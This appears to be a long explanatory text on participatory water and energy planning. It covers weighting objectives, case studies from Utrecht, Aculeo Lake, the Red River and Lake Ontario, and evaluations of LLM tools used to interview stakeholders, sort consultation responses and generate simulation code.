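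The weights also imply prices, which people may find easier to dispute than the weights themselves. The habitat swing covers 200 days, and the crop swing of $8 million is worth three-quarters as much, or 150 days. One more day of environmental flow therefore counts as much as about $53,000 of crop income. If the irrigators find that price absurd, or the fishers find it insulting, the group can revisit the points.

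The formula relies on the strong assumption that the value of a change in one objective doesn't depend on the others. This can fail if, for example, fish need high water in spring to spawn and in autumn to migrate. A good spring is then worth little without a good autumn, and adding the two scores would overrate a plan that provides only one. The formula also allows gains in one objective to offset any loss in another, so enough crop income can outweigh the end of the fishery unless the group has set a minimum that no plan may breach.

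### How weights go wrong

The most common mistake is to ignore the ranges when setting weights. At another reservoir, the environmental flow might never drop below 200 days, so the habitat swing would cover only 100 days. If each day is worth the same as before, the swing should get 50 points, and the weight of habitat should fall from 0.4 to 0.25. Someone who feels that fish matter most may write down 0.4 again, which would double the implied price of a day to about $107,000. In experiments that Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber published in 1993, people adjusted their weights too little when the ranges changed. Card ranking has the same weakness unless the cards state the ranges.

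Splitting an objective tends to increase its total weight. If the fishers divide habitat into spawning grounds, adult fish and river birds, and all five objectives get equal weights, habitat's total weight rises from a third to three-fifths. C then beats A by 73 points to 42, even if each part gets the same scores that habitat had before. One remedy is to weight habitat as a whole against crops and the town, then divide its weight among the parts. Adding forgotten objectives creates more of this work at the weighting stage, and the problem is likely to get worse with long lists such as the Lake Ontario planners' many indicators.

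People may not have a weight in mind before someone asks for one. Few fishers, for example, have considered how many days of river flow equal a million dollars of maize. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued since the 1970s that people often construct such preferences while answering, so the wording and order of the questions can change the result. The answers can still be useful, since people also form considered opinions by answering hard questions, but it is wise to ask in more than one way and let people revise their answers. Some people also give wrong weights deliberately, because a party that expects its points to go into a formula has a reason to exaggerate them.

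### Heating a neighbourhood in Utrecht

*How to build a campfire?* (Van Uffelen, ten Caat and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch project that tried to let people form and question their preferences together. The Netherlands wants to stop heating buildings with natural gas by 2050. In the Noordoost neighbourhood of Utrecht, the main alternatives are heat grids, which pipe hot water to many homes, and heat pumps for individual homes. The process there ran in five phases from February 2025 to April 2026.

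The researchers first looked for questions of justice through 12 interviews, policy documents and a brainstorming session. They then held a workshop with the municipality, a neighbourhood cooperative and the grid operator, where they proposed a question about which heating technologies to use and where to start. The participants found it too technical and changed it to ask for the most just way of doing this. They also ranked the justice issues with stickers, and the top issue was whether to leave the choice of heating to each household or steer everyone towards a quicker change.

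The third phase was a Participatory Value Evaluation, an online survey that put residents in a policymaker's position. They first divided 45 points among nine statements about what matters, such as low costs and freedom of choice. Then they moved three sliders, which set how far to favour collective heating, whether to share costs between neighbourhoods, and how much to spend on fitting the equipment into the streets. As they moved them, the screen showed the effects on household costs, inequality between neighbourhoods and the local surroundings, and whether the neighbourhood would be off gas by 2050.

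The two tasks gave different results. People who had given the most points to low costs still generally chose individual solutions on the sliders, even though these cost more. Their written comments suggest that ideals such as freedom of choice mattered more to them than the money. The missing ranges may also have contributed, since people allocated the 45 points before they knew how much costs could vary. A planner who had used only the first task would have predicted the slider choices badly.

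In the fourth phase, the researchers modelled three extremes: everyone chooses freely, 90% of homes join a heat grid, or every home gets a heat pump. Free choice needed the most total investment and heat grids the least, but heat grids took up the most public space above ground. Seven stakeholders discussed the survey and the model in a final workshop, where an arrow on the wall marked the group's position between free choice and steering. The group slightly favoured steering at the start and moved further that way as they talked. One of their reasons was that if many households freely choose heat pumps, the heat grid becomes too expensive for the rest, which takes an option away from the poorest.

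That example supports van Uffelen and colleagues' main argument that adding up preferences cannot show what is just. People's preferences may reflect self-interest or rest on false information. For example, seven of the 12 people who answered a poll at the final workshop expected heat pumps to be the cheapest solution for the neighbourhood. Some of the people affected also never express their preferences. The 635 residents who completed the survey were older, better educated and more often male, retired and homeowners than the neighbourhood as a whole, and about half of those who started it gave up. The municipality and the cooperative insisted on limiting the survey to Noordoost, so residents elsewhere in Utrecht had no say on whether neighbourhoods should share the costs.

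These are good reasons not to treat a total as the answer, but weaker reasons to trust the workshop instead. Its seven participants were even less representative than the 635 people. The researchers had also added two arguments on behalf of people and nature outside the neighbourhood, one about climate change and one about mining for heat-pump materials, and both favoured steering. The group concluded that residents could not grasp all the constraints, and the municipality felt afterwards that it had a stronger mandate. Van Uffelen and colleagues describe the model's purpose as helping people explore a moral question, and they do not present the arrow as a verdict. Some participants were frustrated that no clear policy came out of it.

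### Interviews by a language model

Most planning bodies cannot afford a long private interview with every fisher, but an LLM interviewer makes this much cheaper. The operator writes instructions listing the topics, the kinds of follow-up question to ask and the things to avoid, such as leading questions. After each answer, the model receives the conversation so far and produces the next question. At the end, it can write a list of objectives for the person to correct. Paid volunteers will talk to such a system at length, as they did in the two-hour interviews behind the Stanford simulations. In 2024, Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel had sociology doctoral students grade interviews that an LLM had conducted by text, and the students rated them about as good as an average human expert's.

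The technique suits value-focused thinking, because much of the work is patiently asking "why?". An LLM could also offer the category names and warnings that helped in the experiments by Bond and colleagues, or explain a swing question again to someone who hasn't understood it. With this help, some of the people who abandoned the Utrecht survey might have finished it.

The same ability makes leading questions likely. If a fisher runs out of ideas and the model proposes "protecting biodiversity", the fisher may well agree, and the summary will list it as the fisher's own concern. An LLM that makes similar suggestions to everyone could also make a divided group look more united than it is. A sensible design would collect the unprompted list first, mark everything the person added after a suggestion, and keep the person's own words next to the summary. To find out whether such interviews work,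 researchers could repeat the master-list experiment with an LLM interviewer and count how many objectives people still miss.

Privacy also depends on who operates the system. A tenant may tell a machine things they would keep from an interviewer who is a neighbour's cousin, but not if the irrigation office can read the transcript.

### Sorting fifty thousand responses

Governments already use AI for a different kind of elicitation, sorting responses to public consultations. The Incubator for AI, a technical team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), developed the UK's best-known tool for this, Consult. According to DSIT's *Consult*, an LLM first judges whether each response agrees with the proposal. It then extracts topics from batches of responses, merges similar topics into a shorter list, and rewords them in neutral terms. Officials can add, edit or remove topics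 before the LLM assigns each response to the topics it mentions.

The Independent Water Commission used the AI tool Consult in its 2025 review of water company regulation in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

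Those percentages are not a fair comparison, since Consult had two chances to match and each group had one. The F1 score is better. It combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose) with recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns theme A to a response and the reviewer assigns A and C, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. On the water responses, Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

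Even this probably makes the tool look better than it is. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) explains that, for a consultation on disability benefits, reviewers saw the themes Consult had chosen and changed them where they disagreed. They left 73% of responses unchanged, and the median review took 19 seconds. When two reviewers separately edit the same labels, their versions will tend to differ more from each other than from the original, however good or bad the original labels were. The water evaluation seems to have worked in the same way, since the Incubator for AI reports that reviewers left 64–69% of those responses unchanged.

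In the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), a similar tool scored 0.93 when people corrected its labels, but 0.75 when its labels were compared with ones people had produced without seeing them. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the tool's labels first may not explain the whole gap. In an early test of Consult, the tool agreed with a supervisor on 62% of themes. Two policy advisers agreed with the supervisor on 70–73%, but with each other only 62% of the time. These results suggest that such tools sort common themes about as well as a second human coder, or perhaps slightly worse.

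Even when responses are sorted accurately, the counts are hard to interpret. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, about 48,000 of them through four campaigns by groups such as Surfers Against Sewage. The number of people who mention a theme therefore depends heavily on which groups organised campaigns. It also doesn't show how much weight respondents give the theme, because nobody asked them what they would give up for it. The themes also mix means with ends. When 361 people explained why they had answered "other" to a question about the outcome they most wanted, the most common theme was nationalisation, at 19%, followed by safe and clean water, at 16%. Nationalisation is usually a means, and an interviewer would have asked its supporters what they wanted it to achieve, which may be lower bills for some and cleaner rivers for others.

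### What happens to rare views

The Commission's summary of those 361 answers lists only the top five themes, with the fifth at 9%, so a concern that 25 people raised would not appear. About 1% of those who identified themselves on the main form, or roughly 16 people, were farmers and land managers. Even a complaint they all shared could be missing from a list like this. The Commission's experts read long submissions from organisations individually, so a fishing association with the staff to write one had a better chance of getting an unusual point across than a fisher who filled in the form.

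The evaluations of Consult provide little evidence about such losses because they concentrate on common themes. For the benefits consultation, the Incubator found that human corrections moved themes by half a place in the ranking on average, but it left out themes with fewer than 5% of the responses. Reviewers marked another 4.5% of responses as making a point that no listed theme covered. The Incubator takes this as reassurance that the list missed no common theme, which seems right, but the list still failed to cover points in some 3,000 responses. When reviewers corrected Consult's labels, they added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so the tool more often missed a theme that applied than assigned one that didn't.

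*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) directly examines losses of this kind in Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy. Geist (2026) reports in *An Illusion of Consensus* that officials used four language models to find common themes in the 64,600 responses. Mahajan took two topics, each with a six-sentence official summary, and used software to measure how close in meaning each person's response was to the nearest summary sentence. People whose closeness score was more than one standard deviation below the average counted as excluded. They made up 16.9% of people on one topic and 15.3% on the other.

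Those totals are less alarming than they look, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls below that line. The differences between groups are more informative. On the topic of trust, 88% of people who distrusted technology companies and their oversight fell below the line, compared with none of those who wrote about building public trust in AI. Not all critics fared badly, since fewer than 1% of those sceptical about AI in education fell below it. Mahajan also found that six responses drawn at random covered the range of opinion better than the official summaries did. That test is somewhat unfair to the summaries, because members of the public naturally write more like each other than like civil servants. It is also hard to know how much of the loss AI caused without a summary written entirely by people for comparison.

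Human teams lose rare views too. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends drafting the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. If one respondent in 200 holds a view, a sample of 150 will miss it almost half the time. A tool that reads every response could do better, and the Department's own tool has a separate search for rare themes, called "golden insights". But rare views can still be lost afterwards, when software or officials merge similar topics and cut the list to a readable length. A comment that "the July release strands young fish in the side channel" can easily become "environmental concerns".

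Consult is still used on a small scale. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes tests on a few live consultations and plans for a wider roll-out in 2027. But the technique is moving towards the kind of local dispute where rare views matter most. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot on local plans, which govern how land in England is used. In Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, 60% of 144 people felt positive about Consult after discussing it, 85% wanted human oversight, and participants suggested more human checking for sensitive and local issues.

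Requiring a minimum number of mentions is a poor way to decide which objectives enter a river basin model. A single mention of a concern, such as a side channel, is enough to put it on the list, and the group can decide how much it matters when it sets the weights. An operator could keep every distinct concern with a link to the original words, show separate counts for each stakeholder group, and ask someone from the smallest groups to check what the software has merged.

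## Turning stakeholders' accounts into a shared model

A fisher who says that the July release strands young fish in the side channel is making a claim about cause and effect. Modellers can test the claim only after they turn it into variables and rules. That takes several decisions, which the fisher will not know about unless the modellers explain them.

### From a complaint to a program

The group first sets the model's scope. To include the side channel, the model has to cover the river below the dam and calculate the river's level at least daily, because a monthly average would hide a sudden drop. The group then draws a causal diagram, with arrows linking causes to effects. In this case, the release floods the channel, young fish swim in, the gates close, the river falls and the channel dries out. People can correct such a diagram without any mathematics. An irrigator might add that the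 gates close suddenly because all the farms finish watering in the same week, which gives the group something else it could change.

Next, the modellers turn the arrows into rules, such as "if the river falls by more than 20 centimetres in a day, 60% of the young fish in the channel die". The fisher gave neither number. River gauges can show how fast the water falls, but probably nobody has counted the fish. The fishers could reduce the guesswork by painting a mark at the water level where the channel is cut off from the river. It also helps to list which numbers come from measurements, which from participants and which from the modellers' guesses.

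Participants then check the model against years they remember. If the model shows a full channel in a summer when the fishers walked across it, the modellers have to find the mistake and bring back a revised version. Some disputes don't need settling because they don't affect the ranking of the plans. If the irrigators say 20% of the fish die and the fishers say 60%, the modellers can run the model with each figure and see whether the ranking changes.

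### Playing by the model's rules

Even after these checks, most participants cannot read the program. Companion modelling therefore uses a game that follows the same rules as its agent-based model. Suppose a canal brings 12 units of water past three farms, each with three fields, and each field needs 2 units. If the players plant every field, those at the head and in the middle of the canal use all 12 units, and the player at the tail loses the whole crop. The players can work this out with tokens. When the simulation repeats the same calculations for 200 farms over 30 years, they understand what it is doing because they have already done it by hand.

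The game also tests the modellers' assumptions about behaviour. If they programmed the simulated farmers to plant every field, but the player at the tail plants only one and looks for paid work, the modellers can ask why and change the program.

River data alone would not reveal some of these rules. In the Koue Bokkeveld, a farming area in South Africa's Western Cape, downstream farmers depend partly on upstream neighbours to release water from private dams. Gwapedza, Barreteau and colleagues (2024), in *Engaging stakeholders to address a complex water resource management issue*, report that gentlemen's agreements helped with these releases until corporate farms made the custom obsolete. The researchers held companion-modelling workshops there to prepare for building an agent-based model with the stakeholders. Attendance and satisfaction rose in the later workshops, which suggests participants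 found the work worthwhile, though there was not yet a plan for sharing the water.

If the game and the simulation use the same rules, a mistake in those rules will look right in both. People may also be more generous with tokens than with their own crops, so the modellers still need records of what farmers actually planted.

### Aculeo Lake

Aculeo Lake, 50 kilometres south of Santiago in Chile, covered 12 square kilometres before it began to dry up in 2010, and it was gone by 2018. In *Cooperation under conflict*, Ocampo-Melgar, Barría and colleagues (2022) describe how they modelled the basin while residents argued over the cause. The regional government had commissioned an ordinary expert study, but a national agency was running talks among the basin's interest groups at the same time. The modellers joined the talks and revised their work in response to the participants' questions.

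The modellers collected questions from stakeholders at five meetings. Questions about where water enters and leaves the basin determined the model's structure, and others suggested remedies to simulate. Some residents believed that people were stealing water through an old channel in the hills. The model could not test this, because a water balance is the same whether a diversion is legal or not. The modellers investigated anyway, because residents were unlikely to trust a model that ignored the question. They visited the channel, studied old aerial photographs and found property documents from 1956 that confirmed the water rights. They then searched the property registry and found that the official database contained only 30% of the rights granted in the basin. If everyone had used their full rights, the lake would probably have dried up in the mid-1980s.

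Participants also changed the proposed remedies. Long-standing residents were suspicious of the lawns at newcomers' second homes, and the modellers thought removing them was a good idea. In confidential interviews, 25 people from nine groups rated a list of proposals from 1 to 3, and nobody agreed with removing the lawns as proposed. Some people who used to work in farming were now gardeners. The modellers therefore simulated gardens with 20% grass, 30% shrubs and 50% cacti, stones or other cover that needs no watering. The interviews also showed that some of the loudest public demands, such as a ban on industrial farming, had little support in private.

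The final simulations combined these gardens with more efficient irrigation and a transfer of water that irrigators on a nearby channel do not use between March and May. With all three measures, the lake would have held about 34 million cubic metres during the drought, or 56% of its volume. Consultation had made the garden measure more acceptable, but the lake's recovery depended mainly on the transfer, which accounted for about 83% of the gain in projections for 2050–2100 under severe climate change.

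The study concluded that drought was the main cause of the lake's disappearance. It also found that a layer of clay separates the lake from the groundwater, so wells were less likely to have drained the lake. People who blamed the wells did not accept this. Some participants took the modellers' repeated corrections as a sign of uncertainty, and their reluctance to name culprits as taking sides. Ocampo-Melgar and colleagues count the presentation of results to the public among the project's worst failures. The talks had funding for only two years, and some participants lost interest in the model when it did not support their views. A later project used the model to study how native forest affects the basin's water.

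The case supports Fiorino's substantive reason for participation better than his instrumental one. The residents' suspicions led the modellers to water rights that were missing from the official database, but finding them did not end the dispute.

### How framing settles results

A model of the Aculeo basin includes the water that the transfer brings to the lake, but not any loss to the river that this water would otherwise have reached. The transfer might look worse if the model's boundary were wide enough to include that river.

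Spatial detail matters in a similar way. Suppose a canal delivers 80% of the water its farms need, and crops fail below 70%. A model that treats all the farms as one predicts no failures. But if the half of the farms nearest the head get 100% and the other half get 60%, half the crops fail. *How should epistemic uncertainty in modelling water resources management problems shape evaluations* (2017) treats merging a region's reservoirs into one as the same kind of choice. It suggests that water companies hesitate to use reservoir software partly because they doubt that it represents the real world.

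The choice of indicator can also hide a difference between plans. Two plans might both keep the environmental flow for 200 days a year, while one misses it in 33 five-day spells and the other in one 165-day spell. Both plans score the same on the indicator from the reservoir example, although far fewer fish may survive the long spell.

In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) tested such choices on the Red River in Vietnam, where four large reservoirs generate electricity, supply farms and protect Hanoi from floods. Full reservoirs produce more power, but flood protection needs empty space. The researchers expressed these goals in four different ways and used an algorithm to search for good operating rules under each.

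The "worst case" framing reflected the agriculture ministry's wish for caution. It used 50 simulated periods of 20 years each, and a damage score that rose steeply once the river at Hanoi passed 11.25 metres. A rival framing used 1,000 separate years and the highest water level in each. Their measures of flooding were:

Worst case = the highest of 50 values of (average daily damage over 20 years)

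Worst 1% = the 99th percentile of 1,000 values of (highest level in the year − 11.25 m)

The dikes at Hanoi are 13.4 metres high, so the "worst 1%" framing capped its measure at 2.15 metres to keep a flood expected once in a hundred years from overtopping them. The other two framings kept the same flood limit but used averages for power and water supply, and one of them also included the goal of keeping power output steady from year to year.

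Quinn and colleagues then retested all the plans on 100 times as many simulated river flows. Several "worst case" plans let the hundred-year flood overtop the dikes, whereas the "worst 1%" plans kept it below the top. This happened largely because the method averaged damage over the years. Suppose one plan causes 6 points of damage every year, and another causes none for 19 years and then 100 points in a single flood. Their 20-year averages are 6 and 5, so the plan with the disaster looks better. The "worst case" plans also kept the reservoirs fuller, so they produced more electricity on average than the safer plans.

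Stakeholder participation had not prevented the mistake. Vietnam's flood-control committee had suggested the damage score, and stakeholders had supplied the alarm levels, but they could hardly have seen from the formula that it would favour electricity. The researchers discovered this by testing each framing's plans against the other framings' measures, which took about 2.1 million hours of processor time for the four searches.

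Lempert and Turner (2020) argue in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* that parties often disagree about what the problem is, and that tools built around a single framing work poorly in such debates. Whoever chooses that framing, often the sponsor, can determine much of the result before anyone compares plans. A group could instead keep several versions of its model and look for plans that do reasonably well in all of them.

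### Drawing the diagram automatically

AI can speed up several of these steps. *Discussoo* (Anjum, Voinov and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that opens the workshop to any number of people online. Participants post comments and reply to each other, and algorithms turn the discussion into a diagram that changes as it continues. Moderators use the diagram to give feedback and guide the discussion. *Understanding, Formalizing, and Reconstructing Mental Models with an Online Tool*, a thesis on Discussoo, explains that the algorithms identify concepts, topics and the tone of comments. The results include concept maps, which show which ideas people connect, and causal loop diagrams, which show how effects feed back on their causes.

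Such a diagram records what people believe, which can include widely shared mistakes. At Aculeo, it would probably have shown an arrow from the wells to the dry lake. That would be a useful record of the dispute, but a poor basis for a simulation unless somebody checked whether the wells had helped dry up the lake.

### From a description to Python code

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) go further and use an LLM to turn a written description into a running program. They give it four prompts in sequence and correct its answers along the way.

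1. The LLM lists the components of a simulation, including what changes over time, what people can decide, what they want and what is uncertain.
2. It describes the problem from several stakeholders' perspectives, each with its own decisions and objectives. The prompt tells it to keep the objectives separate instead of combining them with weights.
3. It joins these perspectives into one model, in which everyone's decisions affect the same environment.
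4. It writes the model in Python, a programming language, so that other software can try out many plans on it.

Researchers compare the written descriptions with a checklist covering the model's purpose, actors, processes and perspectives. They then test the program, partly by running scenarios with known results.

Pei and colleagues tried this on two hypothetical problems with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, a fast model that newer ones have since overtaken. In the lake problem, a standard exercise, a town profits from activities that pollute a lake:

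X(t+1) = X(t) + a(t) + X(t)^q / (1 + X(t)^q) − bX(t) + ε(t)

X is the pollution in the lake, a is what the town adds, ε is the natural inflow and b is the share the lake removes. The fraction is the pollution the lake recycles, and q controls how sharply recycling increases. Once recycling exceeds removal, the lake keeps getting dirtier even if the town stops polluting. With q = 2 and b = 0.42, this happens when X passes about 0.54.

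In one run, the LLM at first treated this threshold as a fixed number. That would be a serious mistake, because nobody knows b exactly. If b is 0.3, the threshold drops to about 0.33, and a lake at 0.4 that looks safe has already passed it.

The other problem concerns a wind-power company that offers electricity for each hour of the next day and pays a penalty if it delivers less than it promised. The researchers gave the LLM either a full or a brief description of each problem, ran each version four times, and counted the rounds of correction.

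| Step | Lake | Electricity, full description | Electricity, brief description |
|---|---|---|---|
| List components | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Add perspectives | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Join perspectives | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Write code | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

On its first attempt, the LLM found 28 of the electricity problem's 29 components from the full description but only 8 from the brief one. The researchers had to supply the missing details, as stakeholders would in a real project. Some of the code also had logic errors, such as a wrongly programmed distribution for natural pollution. After the corrections, the lake programs matched the standard version apart from random variation.

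These results are little evidence of how well an LLM would work in a real dispute. No stakeholders took part, and the researchers already had a correct description, so they could keep correcting the LLM until its output matched. The modellers at Aculeo had no such description to check their work against. Code for the lake problem is also publicly available, so it may have been in the LLM's training data. Pei and colleagues suggest using an LLM to find overlooked perspectives, but in these tests they named the perspectives themselves. For the lake, they named the local community and an environmental regulator, so the tests did not show whether the LLM would have identified fishers.

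The researchers chose the Instant version partly because a slower version, designed to reason for longer, kept adding components that were not in the description. Extra suggestions may help a group that is still listing possibilities, but in a shared model somebody has to check each addition and ask the participants whether it belongs. Newer LLMs should make fewer coding errors, but people who know the river still have to supply local facts, such as when the side channel dries out.

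There is little evidence from other projects. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* found 22 studies by March 2025 that had combined the two techniques. Of these, 20 used the LLM mainly in the running simulation, usually to reason or speak for the agents, and only one focused on generating code.

Easier programming may be most useful for comparing stakeholders' framings of the problem. An LLM could help write one version of the reservoir model that reflects the irrigators' framing and another that reflects the fishers', and the group could test each side's preferred plan in both. People would still have to check two models instead of one.

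### Testing the rules of a welfare algorithm

The same methods can help people examine an AI tool. AI FORA, a research project with case studies in nine countries, studied algorithms that help decide who receives welfare services. *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services* (Ahrweiler and Gilbert, 2026) describes the project's approach. Researchers simulate the current decision process. Stakeholders play it as a game and propose better rules, which the researchers then test in the simulation and use to train a prototype AI tool. Training on agreed rules is meant to avoid copying the biases in past decisions.

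In Catalonia, social workers played a game based on a form that rates people's ability to manage in 13 areas of life. The game used six attributes, including income, housing and health, and players had to share a limited budget among applicants. They often reached different decisions about identical applicants despite using the same form, and they found that the form left out criteria they routinely applied. An algorithm trained on their past decisions would have learned from these inconsistencies without anyone discussing them.

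The evidence that their new rules worked better is weak. In a published example with 12 applicants, eight got worse under the old rules, while all 12 improved under the new ones. But the applicants' first-round scores differ between the two sets of results, so the sets can't be compared directly. The simulation also assumes that anyone who receives support improves by one point, so it can show who gets help under a given rule but not whether the help works.

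Only the Spanish team completed every step. In Estonia, researchers had little information about the employment service's algorithm and limited access to the people who worked with it, so they played the game with university students. In Germany, the model of the asylum procedure grew so broad that the modellers had to rely on their own judgement for many of its rules, and they did not use it for a game with stakeholders. Martha Bicket, who describes these cases in Ahrweiler and Gilbert's book, recommends identifying stakeholders and building relationships with them before the model takes shape.

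## Searching for plans: the Lake Ontario case

Once a group has a model, it can test any plan someone suggests. But people tend to suggest small changes to what they already do, or plans that favor their own side, so nobody may think of a good compromise. In many-objective search, an algorithm generates the plans and the model simulates each one under many possible futures. The algorithm discards a plan if another does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The group then sees the remaining plans and their trade-offs.

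### How an algorithm looks for plans

A plan for a reservoir is usually an operating rule that sets how much water to release based on the date and the water level. Suppose a rule has 12 target levels, one for each month, and each can take 20 settings. That gives 20¹² possible rules, or about 4,000 trillion. A computer that simulated a thousand rules per second would need about 130,000 years to try them all.

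An evolutionary algorithm tries a tiny fraction of the rules and concentrates on the promising ones. A simple version works like this:

1. The algorithm creates a few hundred rules with random settings.
2. The model simulates each rule and calculates its performance indicators.
3. The algorithm discards every dominated rule. If higher scores are better, rule a dominates rule b when fᵢ(a) ≥ fᵢ(b) for every indicator i, and fᵢ(a) > fᵢ(b) for at least one.
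4. It creates new rules by mixing the settings of two survivors, such as January to June from one and July to December from the other, and changing a few settings at random.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and keeps an archive of the rules that no other rule has dominated so far.

The rules in the archive are Pareto-efficient only among those the algorithm tried. Analysts therefore run the search several times from different starting points and check that the results are similar.

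Domination becomes rare as the number of indicators grows. If scores were random and unrelated, a given rule would dominate another one time in eight on three indicators, but only one time in 8,192 on 13. Out of 1,000 such rules, about 29 would remain undominated with three indicators and at least 878 with 13. Real indicators tend to rise and fall together, so a real search eliminates more rules, but it can still leave hundreds. Analysts can shorten the list by setting the smallest difference that counts, such as five days of environmental flow, and it would make sense to ask the fishers for that figure.

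### Testing plans against many futures

A rule that works well with the rainfall of the past 50 years may fail in the next 50. Analysts therefore simulate each rule with many sequences of river flow, including past records, rearranged versions of them and flows from climate scenarios. A robustness measure condenses the results into a single number. The choice of measure can change which rule looks best, as with these three invented rules, whose results are in days of environmental flow a year:

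| Rule | Wet future | Average future | Dry future | Very dry future | Mean | Worst | Futures with at least 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 290 | 260 | 170 | 100 | 205 | 100 | 2 of 4 |
| Q | 230 | 210 | 185 | 115 | 185 | 115 | 3 of 4 |
| R | 200 | 170 | 165 | 145 | 170 | 145 | 1 of 4 |

P has the best average, R has the best worst case, and Q reaches 180 days most often. Another measure is regret, which is how far a rule falls short of the best available rule in the same future. P's largest regret is 45 days, in the very dry future, where R does better. Q's largest regret is 60 days and R's is 90, so P is also best on this measure.

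If one very dry spell would wipe out the fish, the fishers should probably care most about the worst case and prefer R. Someone with savings or insurance may be content with a good average. The threshold also matters, because all three rules pass in three futures out of four if the fish need only 150 days. Counting futures treats them as equally likely, although nobody knows how likely a very dry future is. A similar choice, to average flood damage over 20 years, produced the unsafe plans for the Red River.

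### Leaving the weights until afterwards

An older approach is to set the weights first and have the algorithm search for the plan with the highest weighted total. This produces one plan for each set of weights and can miss compromises altogether. In the earlier table of four plans for one reservoir, A scores 100 for the irrigators, 80 for the town and 10 for the fishers, and C scores 40, 55 and 90. The averages of A's and C's scores are 70, 67.5 and 50. B scores 70, 60 and 50, which is no higher than the average for any of the three, so whatever the weights, A or C will have a total at least as high as B's. The same is true of D. The search would therefore return A or C, and the group might never learn that B existed.

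In 2013 Joseph Kasprzyk and colleagues combined evolutionary search with tests across many futures in a method called many-objective robust decision making, in which people set weights only after they have seen the plans. The weights are also easier to set then, because swing weighting depends on how much each objective can change, and before the search nobody knows how much habitat the river could gain or how much of the crop would be lost. People can also narrow the list without any weights. If the irrigators insist on at least 60 points and the fishers on at least 45, only B meets both demands.

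The search is not neutral even without weights, though, because people choose the indicators, the futures and the settings that the algorithm may change. A party whose interests no indicator measures has no effect on which plans survive. If hundreds of plans remain, the analyst who picks five for the meeting also has a lot of power.

### A treaty that ranked the uses

The United States and Canada searched for a plan for Lake Ontario in roughly this way for a quarter of a century. The lake drains into the St. Lawrence River through the Moses-Saunders Dam, between New York and the province of Ontario. The International Joint Commission (IJC) sets the rules for the outflow. The United States and Britain, acting for Canada, created the commission under the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909. Each country appoints three commissioners, who are supposed to act in the common interest of the people in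 the basins rather than for their governments.

Much of the conflict follows from a simple equation:

Change in the lake's volume = inflow − outflow

The weather determines most of the lake's inflow, so the dam can't keep both the outflow and the lake level steady. Hydropower producers would like a steady outflow, while shoreline owners would like a steady lake level. Environmental groups want the level to vary more naturally, because low-water years let marsh plants sprout on exposed ground and high-water years hold back the cattails that would otherwise take over.

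The lake is also too large to lower or raise quickly. It covers about 19,000 square kilometres, so lowering it by 30 centimetres requires releasing an extra 1,000 cubic metres of water a second for more than two months, and all that water flows past Montreal.

The treaty ranks domestic and sanitary uses of the water first, then navigation, then power and irrigation. It does not allow a use that materially conflicts with one higher on the list. This is stricter than giving each use a weight, because no amount of electricity can make up for serious harm to shipping. The ranking leaves out the environment, recreational boating and shoreline property, although the treaty gives all interested parties the right to a hearing.

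The dam reflects similar priorities. According to *Plan 2014* (2018), a history of the lake's regulation, Ontario and New York built the power works in the 1950s, while the two federal governments built the St. Lawrence Seaway for ships. The first lasting set of rules, Plan 1958-D, followed the treaty's ranking and applied from 1963. Its designers had relied on water records from 1860 to 1954, according to *Conflict Management in Participatory Approaches to Water Management* (Furber, Medema and colleagues, 2016). As conditions changed, operators departed from the plan so often that their unofficial practice became known as Plan 1958-D with Deviations.

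### The study of 2000 to 2006

By 1993, environmental groups and boaters were complaining that the plan did not meet their needs. In December 2000 the IJC set up a Study Board and gave it five years and US$20 million to look for alternatives, according to the IJC's *Review of the Lake Ontario-St. Lawrence River Orders of Approval*. The Study Board used shared vision planning and created work groups for the environment, boating and tourism, coastal processes, commercial shipping, hydropower, and municipal and industrial water supply. Stakeholders joined the group that matched their concerns.

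Each work group studied and modelled its own part of the system and defined its own objectives. The study team then linked these models, so that anyone proposing a rule for the dam could see its estimated effects on all the groups' objectives. A separate Public Interest Advisory Group of volunteers carried information between the Study Board and the public, and its two chairs sat on the Study Board. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Lake Ontario-St. Lawrence River Studies* (2006) praised the study's breadth but criticised, among other things, its treatment of uncertainty.

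The study produced three candidate plans. After public consultation, the IJC chose one, which became known as Plan 2007, and presented it at public hearings. Almost everyone opposed it. Environmental groups thought it did too little for the wetlands, and other stakeholders saw no benefit to themselves. A compromise that scores reasonably well on many indicators can still fail in this way, because nobody gains enough to argue for it.

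Poor facilitation probably doesn't explain the rejection. Furber and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Gemma Carr, Daniel Loucks and Günter Blöschl, who examined the process up to the 2008 hearings and found good access to information, broad representation and impartial facilitation.

The IJC then set up and chaired a single work group of government representatives. The group drew on the study's models and some of its experts, and returned to Plan B, another of the three candidates. Its version, Plan Bv7, would have let the lake's level vary more naturally than Plan 2007. Property owners on the south shore, in New York State, objected that it would cause flooding and erosion, and the IJC modified it again to produce Plan 2014.

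So the plan that won wide support came out of a much more closed group than the one that failed. The earlier participation was still useful, since the government representatives relied on the shared model and already knew from the hearings why people had rejected Plan 2007. But the agreement is hard to credit to shared vision planning alone.

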